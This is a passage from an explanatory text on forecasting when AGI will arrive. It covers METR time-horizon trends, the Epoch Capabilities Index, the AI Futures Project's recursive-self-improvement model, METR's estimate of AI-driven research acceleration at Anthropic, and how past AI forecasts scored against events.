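The first five rows are METR's figures from January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The Mythos figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that the jump to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 did much to make progress appear to be accelerating, although the estimate's interval is so wide that METR staff warned against relying on it.

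METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reported results on a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

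### From a horizon to a date

As with computing power, the forecaster counts the doublings between today's level and the threshold, then multiplies by the doubling time. For example, if the best AI had an 80% horizon of 3 hours in April 2026 and the threshold is a working month of 167 hours, the gap is log₂(167 ÷ 3), or 5.8 doublings. Closing it takes 23 months at four months per doubling, which gives early 2028, or 41 months at seven months per doubling, which gives the second half of 2029. The table adds two higher thresholds.

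| 80% horizon required | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Second half of 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | End of 2029 | Second half of 2032 |

Errors in the measured horizons change the forecast date less than the wide intervals suggest. The interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, or 11 months at the faster pace. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, the true horizons would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same and the forecast date would be only one doubling time later.

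ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, checked this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by recalculating the trend with the uncertainty in human times included. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have underestimated human times for long tasks by more than for short ones, and the real doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

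The choice of years to fit matters more. In January 2026, Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, forecast the 50% horizon for the end of that year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case the faster recent pace was real. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she judged her forecast much too conservative.

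### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR has to pay people to attempt its tasks, which limits how many it can use. Epoch AI takes results from tests that other people have already built. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) merges 41 benchmarks into one scale, by estimating an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time. The link between them is again an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

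expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score about 50%.

Epoch can place old and new models on one long-run scale because some models have scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model has a score only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one. If a third model has scores on both, those scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so Epoch can compare the old model with the new one. A benchmark that today's models have saturated still helps to place older models on the scale.

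Epoch AI also converts ECI values into expected benchmark scores, since an ECI value means little by itself. For example, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 78% on a mock version of a difficult school mathematics contest, but 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A version of GPT-5 nano, three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November, The Epoch Brief, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This was five points above the previous record, a gain that would take about four months at the trend rate. If the trend continued from 174, the best score would reach about 246 at the end of 2031.

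Nobody knows what an AI with a score of 246 would be able to do. The ECI scale has no point that represents human ability, and existing benchmarks are too easy to reveal much about scores that high. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many tests, because Epoch doesn't tie its scale to anything outside the benchmarks, whereas METR ties its scale to human working time. The index can show whether progress has sped up or slowed down, but it can't be used to forecast when AGI will arrive until somebody decides which score counts as AGI.

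### Which horizon would amount to AGI?

A time horizon has units that people understand, but METR's data also gives no basis for treating a month, a year or any other length as the point where AGI begins.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has used time horizons to forecast the arrival of a narrower milestone it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI that a leading AI company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon this would require from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

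By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Their doubt is reasonable. Software engineers look after the same product for years, learn its history and decide what to work on next. An AI could be excellent at separate long tasks without being able to do that.

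The group still defends the method. In the spring it called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, despite its flaws. In August it added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same three people chose the inputs each time and used the same model of how computing and algorithms improve, so it is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

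Minimal AGI covers every kind of cognitive task, so even a good threshold for an Automated Coder would not be a threshold for minimal AGI. An AI with a one-year horizon in software could fall short of minimal AGI. Since most people can't write software at all, an AI with a much shorter horizon might come close if its abilities were even across tasks.

### Work that a program can't score

METR says its results cover mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. It defends the trend by pointing to similar exponential growth that it found in other fields, starting from different levels. If that pattern holds, a forecaster can calculate how much later weaker abilities will reach a given threshold. An ability with a horizon a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind,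 a delay of a little over three years at four months per doubling and nearly six years at seven. AGI needs all the abilities, so its date depends on the last one to reach the threshold.

The pattern may not hold for work that a computer cannot score. Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. This training is difficult for tasks such as choosing a research direction, whose results may take years to judge. METR's November update included some tasks that are hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

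Even within software, METR found that AIs did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of only running an automatic test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared projected horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures for the start of September imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

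Naam's critics objected, among other things, that ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons and that some of the tasks in the data may be impossible. The second objection could explain much of what Naam found, because if more than a fifth of real requests are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no AI can reach 80% success on them at any length. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Although impossible tasks could also hold down growth, forecasters who expect progress on benchmarks to carry over to real work at the same rate need to explain this finding.

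### When the tasks run out

A task suite can't measure the ability of an AI that succeeds at nearly every task in it. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

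METR's note on its modelling assumptions shows that a few tasks can greatly change the result at horizons this long. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on the full suite, but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks METR has made public. The difference came almost entirely from the RE-Bench problems, at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

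The curve can also distort the estimate. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve fall more gradually, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks.

Errors in the task lengths probably push in the same direction. Many tasks will have the longest estimates partly because somebody overestimated them. METR's rough correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of these alternatives fall within METR's published intervals. Adding longer tasks, as METR did in November, solves the ceiling problem only temporarily because the horizon doubles every few months, and tasks that would be hard enough take people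 weeks to complete.

### A straight line or an upward bend

METR plots horizons on a scale where each step up is a doubling, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. Some forecasters expect the line to bend upwards, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. They argue that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require many.

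Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total for n doublings is 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 40 however large n is. Starting again from 3 hours in April 2026:

| 80% horizon required | Steady four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| A working month | Early 2028 | October 2027 |
| A working year | Mid-2029 | May 2028 |
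| Three working years | End of 2029 | July 2028 |
| Unlimited | Never | August 2029 |

After one year, the horizon would have grown 8-fold on the straight line and about 10-fold on the bending one. METR's error bars are often a factor of two in each direction, so a year of data would not be enough to distinguish the two lines, even though their dates for reaching the higher thresholds are more than a year apart. The choice of threshold also affects the date much less on the bending line, which helps when the right threshold isn't known.

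METR tested several curves on the models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also saw no sign that growth was slowing towards a ceiling. *AI 2027* had used a faster-than-exponential curve that reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025 a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. In February 2026 Opus 4.6's was little more than an hour. That curve was too steep, but one that accelerates more gradually could still be right.

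The faster doublings since 2024 could be the start of a bend or a single change to a steeper line. Part of the apparent speed-up may come from METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks taking 2 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than the next tenfold increase. The best models went from 3 to 30 minutes between 2023 and early 2025, but progress didn't slow afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew more than fivefold in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. The November 2026 figure was 3.6 months. These two doubling times look more like a steeper straight line than a continuing bend, although they come from different task suites.

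Progress could slow down or speed up from here. Developers sped it up by devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing to reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep growing once it makes up most of the total. But AI may already be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval for that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times.

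Whether a bend appears to have begun depends on the measure. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, show a recent break from the trend, but the ECI does not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without improving as much at METR's long tasks.

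## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

The trends in AI's abilities come from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI takes over more of that research, progress may not continue at the old pace. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's seed AI was a version of this idea. Forecasters now model it with equations, and their results include some of the earliest predicted arrival dates for AGI from anyone outside the AI companies.

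### The feedback loop

Better AI helps researchers get more done, and their discoveries make the next AI better. Two things hold this loop back. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and new ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much the first of these matters. She starts with effective compute, the measure from her biological anchors model:

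effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Suppose each factor contributes half of the growth. If AI speeds up only the software half, that half must go three times as fast for overall progress to double, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Finding better software in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, then in a simple model

speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

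If the computers stay the same, nine times as much labour only triples the speed of software progress, and a hundred times as much makes it only ten times faster.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that for AI to double a company's overall pace of progress and keep it there for several months, researchers must work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because large teams waste effort on coordination.

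Progress accelerates if each software improvement raises research output by more than it raises the amount of research needed for the next improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of software efficiency raises research output by 50% but makes the next doubling require 30% more research. The next doubling then takes 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 87%, as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If the two percentages are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last and progress slows. Nobody has measured either number well for AI research.

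### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates the loop step by step. For each moment in the simulation, it:

1. adds up the coding that people and AIs do together
2. combines this with experiment compute to get the number of experiments
3. multiplies by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting them
4. converts the result into better software, with diminishing returns
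5. combines software and training compute to get the abilities of the next AI

The next AI then does more of the coding and eventually makes more of the choices. In August 2026 the group added a delay, because a discovery doesn't improve an AI until the company has used it to train a new model. Lifland and colleagues explained that the delay makes very fast growth less likely.

The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI also acquires research taste and becomes a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third stage leads to *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence. A SAR that was good at little besides AI research could fall short of minimal AGI, whereas TED-AI would far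 exceed it.

To date the first stage, the group now gives most weight to a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. This gives

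5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. The full model gave him a date about five months earlier, partly because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes on a larger share of the coding.

The current uplift is hard to measure. An experiment by METR suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because many developers who liked AI tools refused to work without them and so did not take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff gave estimates averaging 4. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 moves the forecast for the Automated Coder to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027.

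The second stage depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and on how much good taste is worth. The group estimates that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, noted in August that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts in research taste in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, though only on tasks with answers that can be checked.

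### How the group's dates moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain fully automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, though close to the year a majority of them thought most likely. Eli Lifland, for example, had a median of 2030 for an AI slightly stronger than the Automated Coder, while the group's model at the time gave December 2028.

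In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had, mainly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research much less before coding was fully automated. The forecasts then moved closer to the original dates again.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
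| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project explained in April that new measurements had led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. By August their median dates for an Automated Coder were only about two years apart, but they disagreed much more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070.

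The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Lifland had given even odds that the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, would not arrive before 2030.

### Grading the scenario

The group also compared the predictions in *AI 2027* with events and assumed that the ratio of actual to predicted pace would hold. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

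The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The time horizon was either on pace or at two-thirds of the predicted pace, depending on which curve is used, because the group had originally published a graph with the wrong one. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

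The scenario allows one year to get from automated coding to superintelligence. At 65% of that pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and with that slowdown their model put the period at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Uplift was the furthest behind of the graded measures, and it is the most relevant one for a forecast that depends on the feedback loop. The authors had concluded that AI was helping researchers far less in early 2025 than they had thought when they wrote the scenario. Their estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. Nine months after that grading, they wrote that the speedup from AI was about five months ahead of the scenario. Their main reason was a new report by METR.

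### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models.

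The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 in the year after. The estimated size of this acceleration depends on the analysis.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how test difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
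| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence too | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive. However, the newer, unreleased models continued the faster pace. Mowshowitz notes that with only public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend.

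METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found a speed-up on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this guess very uncertain. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because implementing them took a day or two, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

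Anthropic's staff also said in informal emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This is close to the speedup Cotra estimates would be needed to double overall progress. The agreement is only mild support, because her estimate is rough and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

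Outsiders can't check the most important parts of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The deletions covered:

- estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving
- key intermediate measures of research progress
- details of possible bottlenecks
- forecasts for future models
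- much of the evidence for the 80% figure and for ruling out training compute

Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the deletions made METR's work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's published curve supports its finding that scores rose faster, but readers have to trust its judgement about the cause.

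Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Its public risk report in August said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR had access to much of the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

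### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the faster progress came from AI. The extra pace is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. With the estimate that includes all developers, the same sum gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or about 1.3.

The figure refers to overall progress, so it implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers' own work. To compare it with *AI 2027*, the group reproduced the scenario's trend in its model, which reached 1.7 in about April 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026).

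Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. A forecaster who trusted the old model should not have accepted the new figure outright. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is true rises to

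(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

Even after that large increase, the figure is more likely wrong than right. The group could fairly answer that it never trusted the model enough to stick to its 4%, and that people inside the companies had been reporting a speed-up for months. But the dates the group calculated from 1.7 still depend on that figure being correct.

### Dates from the separate methods

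The November update used several methods to date a SAR.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
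| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the median from running the full model many times with different inputs and discarding the runs that don't match METR's estimate of the speed-up. Under 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's August version had a speed-up that large, so the median comes from runs that had been unusual. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made the dates later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that matched METR's estimate.

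Davidson's date applies only if better software can keep the loop accelerating without more computers. Most of the other methods assume that AI does not speed up progress any further on the way to a SAR, which could make their dates too late. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the mid-2028 date too early.

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but several of the methods rely on about a year of figures from one company, Anthropic. If its recent pace turns out to be temporary, most of the dates will be wrong.

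Zvi Mowshowitz thought the update was in the right direction but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he warned that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

### The case for a slower course

Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. He debated Kokotajlo on a podcast in November 2026, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises their positions. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation, a different and broader event, is 2040.

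Erdil has argued since 2025 that extra research labour can't drive progress far by itself. Algorithms have improved while computing power has grown enormously, and he thinks the improvement depended on that growth. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. He also expects AI to need data and experience from the rest of the economy before it can do most jobs, and these take time to collect however clever the researchers are.

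*AI 2027* accepts that computing power limits research but argues that good researchers can get around much of the limit, because those with better judgment run fewer useless experiments and can learn more from small ones. It also says that better algorithms have supplied about half of AI's progress since 2020, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast, overall progress would be about five times as fast even if computing power grew no faster than before.

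METR's report seems to support their view, because it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic deleted parts of the report, including the details of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, also argues that growth in compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, AI's share of the acceleration could be well below 80%, and continuing at the new pace would require still more chips.

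Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, has a second objection, about the step from a SAR to TED-AI. People who expect AGI to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that this will quickly give it the skills of a surgeon planning an operation or a diplomat preparing for talks, because the necessary data lie outside AI companies. METR studied how fast Anthropic's models improve at clearly specified tasks, so its report provides no evidence about this step. The AI Futures Model represents the step as more AI research.

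Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, had been closer to Erdil's view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he explains that AI's progress in fields with checkable answers changed his mind. Much of AI research has checkable answers too, since a researcher can train a model and see whether it scores better. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

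In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still thinks that current models lack basic learning abilities, and he rejects the idea that they could automate all office work. But he expects automated research to make so much progress in a single year that the gaps will close soon afterwards. This may happen, because learning quickly from little data is itself a research problem that AI could work on. The argument from mathematics makes a SAR more likely, but it doesn't show how long the gaps elsewhere will last. The 2027 forecast for a SAR is therefore better supported than the forecast for TED-AI before 2028, which requires the second step to take only months.

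Events in 2027 should help settle the disagreement. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

### What "no deliberate slowdown" means

The group's November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August, the group had adopted a similar condition, that development would go as fast as was technically feasible. Before then, some members had assumed this and others had not thought much about it.

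Three weeks after the November forecast, Anthropic did slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new one for capabilities research.

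The delay is deliberate but probably not substantial in the forecast's sense. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's researchers continue smaller-scale work during the delay, and the January run can use whatever they discover. The pause on releases affects customers more than the company's own researchers, who can use unreleased models. A long halt to both training and research at all the leading companies would more likely count as substantial.

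As with Goertzel's forecasts that depended on funding, an estimate of when a SAR will arrive has to include the chance that the condition fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a substantial slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and that the chance of such a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance of a SAR arriving in 2027 is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 49%.

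Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not want the condition to be met. In the November update, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a SAR safe. If a long pause begins in early 2027, nobody will be able to score their forecast for that year. If the only delays are like Anthropic's six-week one and no SAR arrives by the end of 2027, the forecast will have missed.

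## How recent forecasts scored against events

Since 2022, superforecasters, AI experts, members of the public and the heads of AI companies have all made AI predictions whose deadlines have passed, so the groups' accuracy can be compared.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025 the answers to 38 were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. On four questions about AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

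| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

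On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both much worse than answering 50%.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate all new technology. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

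Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still showed no advantage over extending the trend.

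### The expert panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people every month. It began with 339 experts:

- 76 computer scientists
- 76 people in the AI industry, of whom 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
- 68 economists
- 119 people working on AI policy

Another 60 members are superforecasters. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. About 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

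Because the panel stays the same, the institute can track how individuals' opinions change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this may help separate real changes of opinion from noise, which is difficult when each survey has different respondents. In spring 2026, for example, panellists again rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

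*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found wide disagreement among its experts, but no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The public expected slower progress than the experts on most questions.

Many LEAP questions resolve from published data, such as a test score or an electricity statistic. Broad questions have no such data, so the institute settles some of them by asking the panel at the deadline. The answers can then be scored, but panellists have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as AI's progress.

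That design led to a mistake in the first version of the panel's paper, which said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The panellists had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of progress.

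The share of votes an expert expects an outcome to receive can differ from the probability the expert gives that outcome. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 25%. A second expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". Both should answer 25%, although only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

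Two readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected its wording but could not correct the answers. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did. The mistake affected one of the paper's 18 questions, but that question was among the few about AI progress in general.

### Todd's review

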